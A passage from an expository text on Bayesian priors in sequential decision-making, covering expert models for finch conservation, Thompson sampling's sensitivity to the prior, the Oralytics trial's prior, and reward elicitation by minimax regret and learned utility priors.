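After the first success, each expert's weight is their predicted chance of success divided by 1.3, the sum of the four predictions. The agent's estimate of the chance of success rises from 0.33 to 0.44. A failure shifts the weights less than a success does, because all four experts gave failure a fairly high probability.

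### Planning to learn

The agent chooses the action with the highest value, counting both the immediate reward and what comes later:

V(x, b) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + γ × Σ p(x′ | x, a, b) × V(x′, b′) ]

Here p(x′ | x, a, b) is the experts' average prediction, weighted by b, and γ is a discount factor just below one, which gives later rewards less weight. The updated belief b′ appears on the right-hand side, so an action's value includes the benefit of the better decisions its result would make possible. NIMBioS calls this active adaptive management. A passive agent also updates its weights, but plans as if they would never change again.

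To compare the two agents using the invented numbers, suppose that managers must treat two populations in the low state, one after the other, and that all four experts give cat control a 0.35 chance of success. A passive agent uses cat control both times, because 0.35 is more than 0.325, the average prediction for nesting boxes. Its expected number of successes is 0.700, and it learns nothing about the boxes. An active agent tries boxes on the first population. If they work, it uses them again, now with a 0.44 chance of success. If they fail, it switches to cat control. Its expected number of successes is 0.325 + 0.325 × 0.44 + 0.675 × 0.35, or about 0.704. With three populations, the expected number is 1.05 for the passive agent and 1.08 for the active one. The active agent's advantage is small here but grows with the number of decisions remaining.

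Planning this way is hard even for a tiny problem. Chadès and colleagues proved that hidden-model MDPs with a fixed number of steps are PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known for them. With two states and four experts, an exact solver ran out of memory when planning more than five steps ahead. An approximate solver designed for problems with a partly visible state produced a good solution in about half an hour.

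### The strategy and how it performed

With equal weights, the strategy begins with fire and grazing management, which two of the four experts favour. The full strategy was too complicated for managers to read. A solver stores it as a list of vectors, each attached to an action. The agent computes a weighted sum of each vector's entries, using the experts' weights, and takes the action attached to the largest sum. Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2021), in *K-N-MOMDPs*, cut the list for the finch problem from 11,644 vectors to 6 and kept about 98% of its value. The short version also begins with fire and grazing management. If the population reaches the high state, managers continue until it drops, and then provide nesting boxes. If the population stays low, they control cats, and if that doesn't help, they return to fire and grazing management.

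Chadès and colleagues tested the original strategy by simulating a population that followed one expert's matrix. When Expert 2 was right, the agent soon found the best action. When fire and grazing were the main threats, it chose the right action but could not tell Expert 1 from Expert 4, which did no harm because both recommended the same action.

The agent had more trouble when Expert 3 was right. It first favoured Expert 2, because cat control worked well, as both experts had predicted. In the run the paper shows, the agent spent its first six steps on fire management and cats, then used nesting boxes in ten of the remaining eleven. If each step is a year, as on the paper's graph, the agent took six years to start using the best action. These simulations test whether the agent can find the right expert when there is one, not whether any of the four was right about real finches.

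### When no expert is right

A model that no expert proposes has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. Suppose that nesting boxes work with probability 0.8, but the four invented experts estimate 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If managers also have an action known to work with probability 0.7, the agent will never try the boxes, because no expert rates them above 0.6, and so it will never collect the data that would prove all four experts wrong.

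If managers do try the boxes and see eight successes in ten attempts, Expert A's weight rises to 92%. The weights only compare the experts with one another, so this means Expert A's predictions are less wrong than the others', not that they are right. An analyst can catch the error by comparing Expert A's predictions directly with the data. If the true chance were 0.6, the probability of at least 80 successes in 100 attempts would be less than 1 in 10,000, but managers won't get 100 observations from a finch population.

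Another safeguard is to give some weight to a hypothesis that none of the experts holds. Suppose the analyst gives 10% of the weight to a flat Beta(1, 1) prior and divides the rest equally among the experts. After eight successes in ten attempts, the extra hypothesis has a weight of 23%. After 80 in 100, its weight is over 99%, and its estimate of the chance of success is 0.79. It also gives the agent a reason to try the boxes in the first place, but the reason is weak because the initial probability that they work more than 7 times in 10 is only 3%.

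Chadès and colleagues call it simplistic to assume that the panel contains the true model. Adding models makes it more likely that one is close to the truth, but harder to identify the right one from few observations. They recommend that each management option be the best choice under at least one model. The four finch experts come close, since each of the three active measures is favoured by at least one of them.

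### The price of a small prior probability

A prior can also give the true model a positive but very small probability p. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) proves the bound mentioned earlier, that regret over T steps grows at most like √(T/p) when p is small. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so Thompson sampling's regret does grow this fast in the worst case.

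Liu and Li's worst case for a poor prior has two actions. The safe action has a mean reward of ½ under both models, so the agent learns nothing from trying it. The other has a mean reward of ½ + Δ if the true model holds and ½ − Δ if its rival does. Thompson sampling chooses the better action only when it draws the true model, which at first happens with probability p. Otherwise it picks the safe action and loses Δ. Liu and Li set Δ to 1/√(8pT), which is so small that about pT trials of the better action are not enough to tell which model is true. An agent that loses Δ on most of T steps has a regret of roughly TΔ, or √(T/(8p)).

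With four equally weighted experts, one of whom is right, p = 1/4. If p were 1/100, the bound would be five times as high. At p = 0 the agent never tries the better action, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general.

These results apply only loosely to the finch problem, because they concern bandit problems, in which actions bring rewards but don't change the state, and because the finch agent plans ahead instead of sampling.

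Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that with K actions and n steps, average regret is at most 14√(nK), whatever the prior. But this average weights possible truths by the prior itself, so a truth to which the prior assigns low probability barely affects it. The bound therefore offers little protection if the prior comes from an overconfident expert.

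### Replacing the experts

In 2021, Pascal, Akian and colleagues, in *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver*, proposed doing without expert models altogether. A policy for the finch problem names one action for each state, so with two states and four actions there are only 16 possible policies. The solver builds one model for each:

1. Draw many transition matrices at random.
2. Work out the best policy for each matrix.
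3. Group the matrices that share a best policy.
4. Average the matrices in each group.

The 16 averages replace the four experts, and the agent updates their weights in the same way. The true matrix need not be among the averages, as long as the agent settles on a model with the same best policy.

Pascal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the finch problem over 50 time steps, measuring how much value each lost relative to a manager who knew the true matrix. When they drew the true matrix at random, the four-expert agent lost 78% and the universal solver lost 20%. This comparison favours the universal solver, because the test matrices came from the same uniform distribution used to build its models. That distribution includes many populations that would recover quickly without help, which is implausible for a threatened bird. The result shows that the four experts' opinions make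 a poor prior when the true matrix is unrelated to them.

The second comparison is more damaging to the expert panel. With Expert 3's matrix as the truth, the four-expert agent lost 28% and the universal agent only 4%, although the panel included the correct model. Pascal and colleagues explain that two experts favoured fire and grazing management, so the agent tried nesting boxes only as a last resort. The four-expert plan is the best on average across the panel's opinions, but it can still do badly when the only expert who disagrees is right. When several experts share the same training and view, weighting the experts equally counts that view several times. An analyst could reduce the problem by giving equal weight to each distinct recommendation instead of each expert.

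The researchers also tried the counting approach from the workshop example, with a separate Beta distribution for each unknown probability. In an hour of computing, it could plan only five steps ahead on the finch problem. Over those five steps, it did about as well as the universal solver.

The universal solver handles only two states, and the number of models it needs grows with the square of the number of actions. For the long-footed potoroo, a marsupial that managers protect by baiting foxes at one of six intensities, it needed 36 models and still lost 36%. Pascal and colleagues did not use the knowledge that some baiting levels are clearly better than others, which they expect would improve the results.

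### How many questions a transition table needs

The finch experts had to supply only eight probabilities each because the problem has two states. A table for n states and m actions has m × n × (n − 1) free probabilities, since each row must sum to one. With 10 states and 4 actions, an expert would have to supply 360 probabilities, which would take six hours at a minute per answer. A full Dirichlet prior requires another 40 answers, one for each pair of state and action, to specify how many observations the expert's opinion should count as.

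Chadès and colleagues also built a larger version of the finch problem, with 81 states that describe dingoes, cats, long-tailed finches and Gouldian finches. A full table for four actions would have 25,920 free probabilities, which is too many to ask an expert for, so they used a factored model, which describes each part of the system separately and lists what it depends on. If each species can be at one of three levels, and its next level depends on its current level and that of one other species, then each species has nine combinations of causes, with two free probabilities for each. The model then needs 72 probabilities per action, or 288 in total. The expert must first say which species affect which, but an ecologist can usually answer that more easily than any question about probabilities.

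Factored models also help the agent learn faster. In experiments by Ross and Pineau on a chain of ten computers, each computer's next condition depended only on its own condition and its neighbours', so a factored model had 72 probabilities, compared with 10,240 if each computer could depend on all ten. Agents with a factored model earned the best possible reward within 200 steps, and an agent without one took much longer. In a tree of 13 computers, the agent without a factored model had not improved after 1,500 steps.

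In the same experiments, an agent that had to discover the connections in a densely connected network learned the dynamics faster than one that knew them from the start. The first agent could begin with a simpler model that was wrong but needed less data. An expert who lists every real influence can therefore leave the agent with more probabilities than it can estimate.

Experts can also state limits instead of exact probabilities. *Optimising Learning with Transferable Prior Information* (Sunmola, 2012) distinguishes absolute constraints, such as "this works between 85% and 95% of the time", from relative ones, such as "these two moves are equally likely" or "this outcome is more likely than that one". The prior is a truncated Dirichlet distribution, in which the analyst sets the density to zero wherever a constraint fails and rescales the rest. If the constraints are linear, a standard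 optimisation method converts them into a lower and an upper bound for each probability. For a hospital robot trying to dock, Sunmola derives a range of 0.007 to 0.06 for one outcome and 0.87 to 0.923 for another.

A few comparisons can rule out most of the possible transition matrices. Suppose an ecologist says only that doing nothing is the least effective of the four finch actions in both states. If all eight probabilities were initially independent and uniform, this would exclude 15/16 of the possible matrices. It would also remove many of the implausible populations from the universal solver's random draws.

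Sunmola tested constraints with a robot moving around a small grid, where each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise sent the robot sideways. Over fifty trials, an agent whose prior limited the probability of success to 0.9 ± 0.05 collected more reward than the same agent with a flat prior. But Sunmola centred the constraint on the true value, so the experiment did not test what happens when an expert's limits are wrong. Hard limits exclude the true value if it falls outside them, so analysts should widen experts' intervals, which are usually too narrow, before using them as limits.

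### From the finch to hihi and wolves

According to NIMBioS, the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted adaptive management with several rival models in the mid-1990s to set hunting quotas for mallards. Such uses are still uncommon. In *Simulating demography, monitoring, and management decisions to evaluate adaptive management strategies* (2025), Canessa, Converse and colleagues attribute this partly to optimisation methods that force managers to simplify their problems heavily.

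They borrow an alternative from fisheries and apply it to the hihi, a New Zealand bird. Managers set the objectives and propose several adaptive strategies. A simulation of the birds, the monitoring and the learning then predicts how well each strategy would do. Because the computer compares only a handful of strategies instead of searching through all possible ones, the population model can be more realistic. However, this method can miss the best strategy if nobody proposed it.

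Monitoring data can also replace most expert input. Gimenez, Keller and Milleret (2026), in *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty*, asked how many wolves France should allow hunters to remove in a year. They started with weakly informative priors and learned the population's growth rate from annual estimates based on genetic samples. They chose a quota for one year without accounting for the value of what managers would learn from it. They name adaptive management and models with hidden states as the natural extension.

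When the dynamics are estimated from data, people need to supply only the numbers that describe what managers want. In the wolf example, each wolf removed is worth a net 0.25 points, and the penalty is 100 points times the probability that the population falls below 900. Removing four more wolves therefore offsets one extra percentage point of risk. Gimenez and colleagues chose these values for illustration and write that decision-makers should ideally help set them.

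## Observed rewards: the prior in a toothbrushing trial

In some problems, an instrument measures the reward after every decision, but how much each action changes the reward is unknown. Oralytics, a smartphone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, is a well-documented example. In a clinical trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024, a learning algorithm decided when the app should send a prompt, such as feedback on brushing or a motivational message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles took part for 70 days each. The algorithm made a decision before each morning and evening brushing, for a total of 140 per person.

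### The reward

Every participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors. The brushing score was the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. It was zero at 48% of decision times, so the data were very noisy.

The scientists on the team believed that a prompt could not harm the next brushing, but that too many prompts would annoy people and make later ones less effective. An MDP could represent this as a change in the person's state, but 140 noisy observations per person are too few to estimate transition probabilities. The team therefore used a contextual bandit, a simpler method that models only the immediate reward in each situation, and built the scientists' belief about later effects into that reward by subtracting a penalty for burdensome prompts. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*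 (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains the penalty, and *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives its final size. The algorithm subtracts 80 points for a prompt if the person has recently averaged more than 111 seconds and received prompts at more than half of the decision times. It also subtracts 40 if the person received prompts at more than 80% of decision times, however well they brush. For example, if someone who brushes well and has received prompts 60% of the time scores 120 after another prompt, the algorithm records a reward of 40.

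### A Gaussian prior on the effect of a prompt

The algorithm models the reward as a baseline, plus the effect of a prompt if it sends one, plus noise. The effect depends on the situation:

effect = β₀ + β₁ × evening + β₂ × past brushing + β₃ × past prompts + β₄ × app use

"Evening" is 1 in the evening and 0 in the morning, and "app use" is 1 if the person opened the app the day before. The other two features are averages over roughly the past week, rescaled to between −1 and 1. For brushing, zero means an average of about 90 seconds, and for prompts, it means prompts at half of the decision times. The baseline has the same form with its own coefficients. This is Bayesian linear regression, in which the analyst puts a prior on the coefficients and Bayes' rule updates it. The team chose a linear model partly because domain experts can read its coefficients and criticise them.

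Each coefficient has a Gaussian (normal) prior with a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation determines how much data the prior is equivalent to, as pseudo-counts do for a Beta prior. If the algorithm sends prompts half the time and the other coefficients are known, a prior with standard deviation s is equivalent to data from 4σ²/s² decisions, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The team set σ² to 3,878, which means that scores typically differ from the model's prediction by about 62 seconds. A prior with a standard deviation of 17 is therefore equivalent to 54 decisions, and one with a standard deviation of 56 to only 5.

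The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data, weighted by the number of decisions each represents. Suppose the prior mean for β₀ is zero with a standard deviation of 17, the prior represents 54 decisions, and the data alone suggest an effect of 10 seconds. The posterior mean is then 5 seconds after 54 decisions and about 9 seconds after 540.

All participants shared one set of coefficients, which the algorithm updated every Sunday using everyone's data. Pooling the data ignores differences between participants but reduces noise. When Trella and colleagues simulated the trial afterwards, the average score was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 with a separate model for each person.

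### What came from the pilot and what came from judgement

The team first planned to build the prior from an earlier study of 32 people who received no prompts. Such data can inform the baseline but not the effect of a prompt. The final prior used a pilot study in which nine people received prompts for 35 days. The team fitted the model separately to each person and divided each coefficient by the standard deviation of that person's scores to get a standardised effect. The team then discussed these results with domain scientists, rather than asking them for medians and quartiles as in a SHELF session.

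They agreed that if a feature's average standardised effect was larger than 0.15 in either direction, its prior would take the mean and standard deviation of the nine estimates. Otherwise, the prior mean would be zero and the standard deviation would be half that of the nine estimates. Trella and colleagues call the halving arbitrary. Analysts can also use data to set a prior's weight. The results for the effect of a prompt were as follows.

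| Coefficient | Standardised effect in pilot | Pilot mean | Pilot standard deviation | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | −0.04 | −2 | 23 | 0 | 12 |
| Past brushing | 0.02 | 1 | 65 | 0 | 33 |
| Past prompts | −0.14 | −17 | 69 | 0 | 35 |
| App use the day before | 0.81 | 53 | 56 | 53 | 56 |
| Intercept (β₀) | −0.86 | −57 | 35 | 0 | 17 |

The intercept is an exception to the rule. In the pilot, a prompt appeared to reduce brushing by 57 seconds when all the other features were zero. The scientists considered this impossible, so the team treated the intercept as insignificant, set its mean to zero and halved its standard deviation. The zero is therefore based on judgement rather than on the pilot data, unlike the 53 for app use.

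Overruling nine people's data is defensible because each person contributed only 70 decisions, from which the team estimated 15 coefficients. But the estimate for app use, which the team kept, has the same weakness. With nine participants, the standard error of each mean is a third of the standard deviation in the table, so the intercept was five standard errors from zero and the effect of app use was less than three. The median effect of app use was only 21 seconds, so a few people pulled the mean up. The mean effect of 53 seconds would also be very large when the average score is about 70.

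Replacing only one of the two numbers also changed the meaning of the other. In the pilot estimates, a prompt reduced brushing by 57 seconds if the person had not used the app and by about 5 seconds if they had, so app use offset about 53 seconds of a harmful effect. With the intercept set to zero, the same 53 seconds become a large benefit. An analyst who overrules one coefficient should therefore show the experts what the whole model now predicts, as in the evaluation stage of an elicitation.

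The prior's width offers some protection against a wrong mean. The team set its standard deviation to 56 seconds using the spread between individuals. But a pooled model has only one coefficient for everyone, and the pilot's standard error for the average effect of app use was about 19 seconds. The prior is therefore about three times as wide as that standard error, a little more than the widening needed to correct for typical expert overconfidence.

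A Gaussian prior also can't represent the scientists' belief that prompts never harm the next brushing. With a mean of zero, it gives harm a probability of one half. A prior that excluded negative values would have matched the belief better, but it would have complicated the weekly updates and could not have represented prompts that reduce the reward through the burden penalty.

### From the prior to a prompt

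Suppose it is morning, the person has averaged about 90 seconds, and the app has sent prompts at half of the recent decision times, so that all features except app use are zero. If the person did not open the app yesterday, the effect of a prompt has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 17, so the chance that the prompt helps is 50%. If the person did open the app, the mean is 53 and the standard deviation is √(17² + 56²), or about 59. Zero is 0.9 standard deviations below that mean, so the chance that the prompt helps is 82%.

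Ordinary Thompson sampling would send prompts with exactly these probabilities. The deployed algorithm smooths them. It converts each possible effect x into a probability of sending,

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 3e^(−0.515x))

and averages ρ(x) over the current belief. An effect of −10 seconds gives a probability of 20%, no effect gives 35%, and an effect of +10 seconds gives 79%. The next table applies the formula to the published prior and to a prior that kept all the pilot estimates.

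| Situation | Prior | Mean effect (seconds) | Chance that a prompt helps | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App not used | Pilot estimates unchanged | −57 | 5% | 23% |
| App not used | Published prior | 0 | 50% | 47% |
| App used | Pilot estimates unchanged | −5 | 47% | 47% |
| App used | Published prior | 53 | 82% | 68% |

The scientists' veto thus doubled the initial rate of prompts for people who had not used the app, and raised it by nearly half for people who had. (A figure caption in the design document gives 5 instead of 3 for one constant in the formula, which would change these probabilities by about one percentage point.)

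The team introduced smoothing mainly so that a repeat of the trial would produce similar probabilities, which makes the results easier to analyse. It also limits the damage from a bad prior. The finch agent might never try nesting boxes if no expert rated them highly, but this algorithm sends a prompt at least 20% of the time and withholds one at least 20% of the time. It therefore keeps collecting the data that could correct its prior. However, even after it has learned which action is better, it takes the worse one at one decision in five.

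### How long the prior mattered

The algorithm used only the prior until the first Sunday after the fifteenth person had started. At the planned rate of five new participants every two weeks, Trella and colleagues expected this to take about five weeks, so the first participant would spend half of the 70 days under the prior. By then, the trial would have collected several hundred decisions. The intercept's prior had the weight of only 54, so the prior would lose most of its influence soon after learning began.

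In simulations, the team tried ending this period after the fifth participant instead. The average score changed by less than 0.2 seconds in all twelve settings. This suggests that the timing hardly mattered, but the simulations are a poor test of the prior. The team based the simulated participants on a study without prompts, so it had to invent the effects of prompting, and it never allowed a prompt to reduce brushing. All the algorithms also started from the same prior. The simulations therefore could not have revealed a problem if the scientists had been wrong to reject the pilot's negative effect.

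### What the algorithm learned

Random choices of action can produce trends, so a rising estimate during the trial does not prove that the algorithm learned anything. Trella and colleagues used resampling to check whether it had. They simulated each of the 72 participants with usable data. For a given situation, they removed the effect of prompts, reran the whole trial 500 times, and recorded how the algorithm's estimate moved. They counted it as evidence of learning if the estimate in the real trial moved well outside the range of these reruns.

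They examined 16 situations and found that the algorithm had learned that prompts worked in some and not in others. They describe three in detail:

- In the evening, for people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, prompts were effective, and the evidence was real.
- In the morning, for people who brushed almost ideally, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app, prompts were ineffective, and again the evidence was real.
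- In the morning, for people who brushed poorly, had received prompts 45% of the time and had not opened the app, prompts seemed to become effective, but the reruns showed similar trends by chance.

In the morning situation with app use, the prior gave prompts an 82% chance of helping, but the algorithm learned that they did not help. The prior gave them only a 50% chance in the evening situation without app use, where the algorithm learned that they worked. Two situations are too few to show whether the average effect of app use was positive. The burden penalty may also have lowered the estimate for good brushers, because a linear model spreads a penalty in one situation to similar ones. Still, the data were able to move the algorithm away from the one strong belief in its prior because that belief carried only about as much weight as data from five decisions.

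Trella and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were redesigning the algorithm for a second phase. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a randomised trial of Oralytics with 230 participants, running from January 2026 to September 2027. The team does not appear to have published a revised prior for this trial.

### Keeping the widths and dropping the means

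A more recent design for another health app uses earlier data more cautiously. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm for ADAPT, a trial with heart patients. The algorithm will decide twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest physical activity. About 75 people will use it for 36 weeks. Its reward is a weekly measure of how people feel about being active, so twelve decisions share one reward.

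Unlike Oralytics, this algorithm learns separately for each person and has at most 36 weekly rewards to learn from. Experts contributed a causal diagram instead of numbers. In the diagram, a suggestion can improve people's feelings about activity by getting them to move and to expect to enjoy it. It can also make the app seem less useful, which worsens those feelings a week or more later. The diagram determines which measurements the algorithm uses and how it divides credit among the twelve decisions.

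The prior's values come from an earlier trial in which 28 participants met the inclusion criteria. A regression on everyone's data gives the prior means, and the variation between participants gives the variances. That variation is the right measure of uncertainty here because each new learner has to estimate the coefficients of one new person.

Liu and colleagues then discard part of this prior. They reset the means to zero and multiply the variances by ten for the coefficients that determine each action's value and for those that divide daily measurements between the morning and afternoon decisions. They keep the original means in the models that estimate people's feelings and that redistribute the weekly reward. The algorithm therefore still uses the earlier trial to interpret its data, but its prior no longer favors either action.

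The same reset would have lowered the Oralytics prior's chance that a prompt helps after app use from 82% to 50%, and the prior on the intercept would have been worth 5 decisions instead of 54. With pooled data, the algorithm could have made up the difference in a few weeks, but a learner with only one person's data has much less opportunity. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the standard version of their algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random. Only a version that redistributed the weekly reward among the twelve decisions did better, and its advantage was small unless suggestions had a strong effect. These comparisons varied the reward and the planning method but not the prior means, so they don't show how much the reset hurt performance.

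### How much reward a wrong prior can cost

A theorem limits the cost of a wrong prior over a fixed number of decisions. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two agents that both use Thompson sampling. One has the correct prior P, meaning the distribution from which nature draws the problem, and the other has a different prior P′. Over H decisions, their expected total rewards differ by at most

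2 × H² × ε × B

Here B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. The distance ε, called total variation, is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two priors. It ranges from 0 for identical priors to 1 for priors that do not overlap.

The bound grows with the square of H because a longer trial gives the two agents more chances to choose differently and more decisions at which to lose reward afterwards. At each decision, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2ε on average. Over H decisions, the probability that the two agents choose differently at least once is therefore at most 2Hε. After that, the agent with the wrong prior can lose at most B at each decision, or HB in total. Multiplying the two gives the bound, 2H²εB. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that some priors lead to a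 loss this large, up to a constant factor.

The theorem covers more cases than the bound by Liu and Li, which applied to two actions and a finite list of models. It holds for any two priors, extends to contextual bandits, and has a similar version for Gaussian priors, which allow effects of any size. It also applies to smoothed sampling, because an agent that draws one value from its belief and then randomises its action is no more sensitive to the prior than ordinary Thompson sampling.

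For a short trial, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the prior is almost exactly right. No agent can lose more than HB, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2H). With 10 decisions, this limit is 5%. With the 140 decisions of one Oralytics participant, it is 1/280, or about 0.4%. Halving a Gaussian's standard deviation, as the team did for four of the five coefficients in the table, moves the prior by a distance of 0.32, about 90 times the limit. If we pool all 11,060 planned decisions of the 79 participants into one problem, the limit falls to about 1 in 22,000.

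These figures describe the worst case, so a prior that violates the limit may still reduce the reward very little. But for a trial this short, we can't rely on the usual argument that data will eventually correct any prior that gives the truth some probability. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this argument concerns long horizons, and that a short one may leave too little time for the correction.

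Researchers also can't replace a bad prior halfway through a trial. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) calls the design decisions for such a trial a "one-way door", because the team has to keep them until the trial ends. Researchers should therefore test a prior before the first participant joins, including on simulated people for whom the experts are wrong. For Oralytics, that would have meant simulating some people who brush less after a prompt, as the nine in the pilot seemed to do.

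## Rewards only a person knows: asking what someone wants

The toothbrush in the Oralytics trial measured a reward after every decision, but no sensor can measure what a person values. Suppose the workshop owner has to choose between a maintenance policy that keeps ten Saturdays a year free and one that leaves enough machine time for six rush orders from a loyal customer. An agent can count Saturdays and orders, but it can't learn from a year of running the machine how much she values a free Saturday, so that data will never correct a wrong prior about this. The agent could try to infer the value from her behaviour or have a language model guess her trade-offs, but the direct way is to ask her, and to ask again if the first answer leaves too much uncertainty.

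### Asking only what the choice requires

Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, developed an elicitation method for MDPs whose rewards are only partly specified. People find it slow and difficult to state exact rewards, so the agent starts with a lower and an upper bound on each reward and narrows them only as far as the choice of policy requires:

1. For each policy, find the rewards within the bounds under which it loses most compared with the best policy for those rewards. This loss is the policy's worst-case regret.
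2. Choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, and stop if that regret is small enough.
3. Otherwise, ask a bound query, a yes-or-no question of the form "Is this reward at least b?" Pick the one that promises to reduce the smallest worst-case regret most.
4. Tighten the bound according to the answer and go back to step 1.

In symbols, the agent solves

min over π of max over r and π′ of [ V(π′, r) − V(π, r) ]

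where V(π, r) is the total reward of policy π if the rewards are r. Regret here compares policies under rewards the agent doesn't know, whereas in earlier sections it measured what an agent loses while it learns.

Let r₁ be the value of a free Saturday and r₂ the value of a rush order, both in thousands of euros. The owner says r₁ is between 0 and 1 and r₂ is between 0.5 and 1. Policy 1 earns 10 × r₁ and policy 2 earns 6 × r₂. Policy 1 has its largest regret, 6, when r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1. Policy 2 has its largest regret, 10 − 3 = 7, when r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0.5. The agent prefers policy 1 for now because its largest regret is smaller. The table shows how asking each of two possible questions would change this.

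| What the agent knows | Worst-case regret of policy 1 | Worst-case regret of policy 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial bounds | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| r₁ is at least 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| r₁ is below 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| r₂ is at least 0.75 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| r₂ is below 0.75 | 4.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

The question about Saturdays is far more useful. The range of r₁ is twice as wide as that of r₂, and policy 1 collects r₁ ten times, while policy 2 collects r₂ six times. A quick way to find promising questions is to multiply each reward's range by the number of times a policy collects it, which gives 10 for r₁ and 3 for r₂.

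A threshold of 0.45 is slightly better than the midpoint. If the agent asks whether r₁ is at least 0.45, the smallest worst-case regret falls to 1.5 whatever she answers. Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* shows how to compute the best single question efficiently for one-off decisions. But choosing questions one at a time can stall. After a "yes" at 0.45, no single question is certain to reduce the regret further, although an answer could still settle which policy to choose. If she says that r₁ is at least 0.6, policy 1 earns at least 6, which policy 2 can never beat, so the agent can stop even though r₁ might still be anything from 0.6 to 1.

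The agent can also hedge by choosing at random. If it picks policy 1 with probability 7/13 before asking anything, its worst-case expected regret is about 3.2 instead of 6.

A real MDP has far too many policies to list, and computing the smallest worst-case regret is intractable in general. Even the policies that are best for some reward within the bounds are usually too numerous to consider, so Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, work with a small set of them, adding and removing some as the answers come in. Assuming that the reward is a sum of parts that each depend on a few features also saves effort, because the person can answer questions about the parts. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, tested this approach on the automatic management of computer systems and on assistive technology.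 They note that an agent can often find a good policy without a complete reward function.

### A prior from earlier people

Worst-case regret doesn't depend on how plausible each value is. If all values within the owner's bounds are equally likely, policy 1 has an expected loss of only 1.05, compared with a worst case of 6. But the agent needs a prior to calculate an expected loss, and it isn't obvious whom to ask for one. Nobody is an expert on what a stranger wants in the way that a mechanic is an expert on repairs in general. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013), which first appeared in 2000, proposes learning the prior from people who have already answered the same questions.

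Chajewska and Koller use prenatal testing as their example. A pregnant woman can have no test or one of two tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. An outcome combines the type of test, the condition of the fetus, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what she knows about the condition, and whether she can have a later pregnancy. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes. Interviewers could cover about ten per hour, so a complete interview would take about eleven hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

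The interviewers measured utilities, numbers that play the same role as rewards, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. In a standard gamble, a woman chooses between an outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Her utility for the certain outcome is the value of p at which she has no preference between the two. Each choice is a bound query. For example, if she prefers the certain outcome when p is 0.6, her utility for it is at least 0.6.

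Chajewska and Koller built their prior from the answers of 51 women, each of whom had rated 22 outcomes. The prior is a mixture of Gaussians, which divides the population into groups with similar preferences and gives each group its own normal distribution. The best model had three groups. They also looked for ways to split the utility into parts. If the five attributes contributed separately, nine numbers would determine all 108 utilities, but earlier researchers had rarely found preferences that simple. In the learned models, the utility of losing a pregnancy depended on the condition of the fetus and on the prospect of a later pregnancy. Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that the details are uncertain with 51 women, but the result is a reason to check whether attributes contribute separately to a person's rewards before assuming that they do.

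Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use such a prior to choose questions. A question's value is how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's decision. In the workshop, with all values equally likely, policy 1 earns 5 on average and policy 2 earns 4.5. Suppose the agent asks whether r₁ is at least 0.5. After a "yes" it chooses policy 1 and expects 7.5, and after a "no" it chooses policy 2 and expects 4.5. The average is 6, so the question is worth 1. Knowing both rewards exactly would be worth only 1.05, so this one answer provides almost all the benefit. Chajewska and colleagues also prove that, for independent utilities, the best threshold lies where two strategies have the same expected utility. Here that is where 10 × r₁ = 4.5, or r₁ = 0.45. Minimising worst-case regret gives the same threshold here.

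They tested the method by learning the prior from four-fifths of the women and simulating interviews with the rest. The computer stopped asking questions when the expected loss fell below a threshold. The ranges in the table cover mothers of different ages.

| Stopping threshold | Average number of questions | Most questions | Average utility lost | Largest utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
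| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

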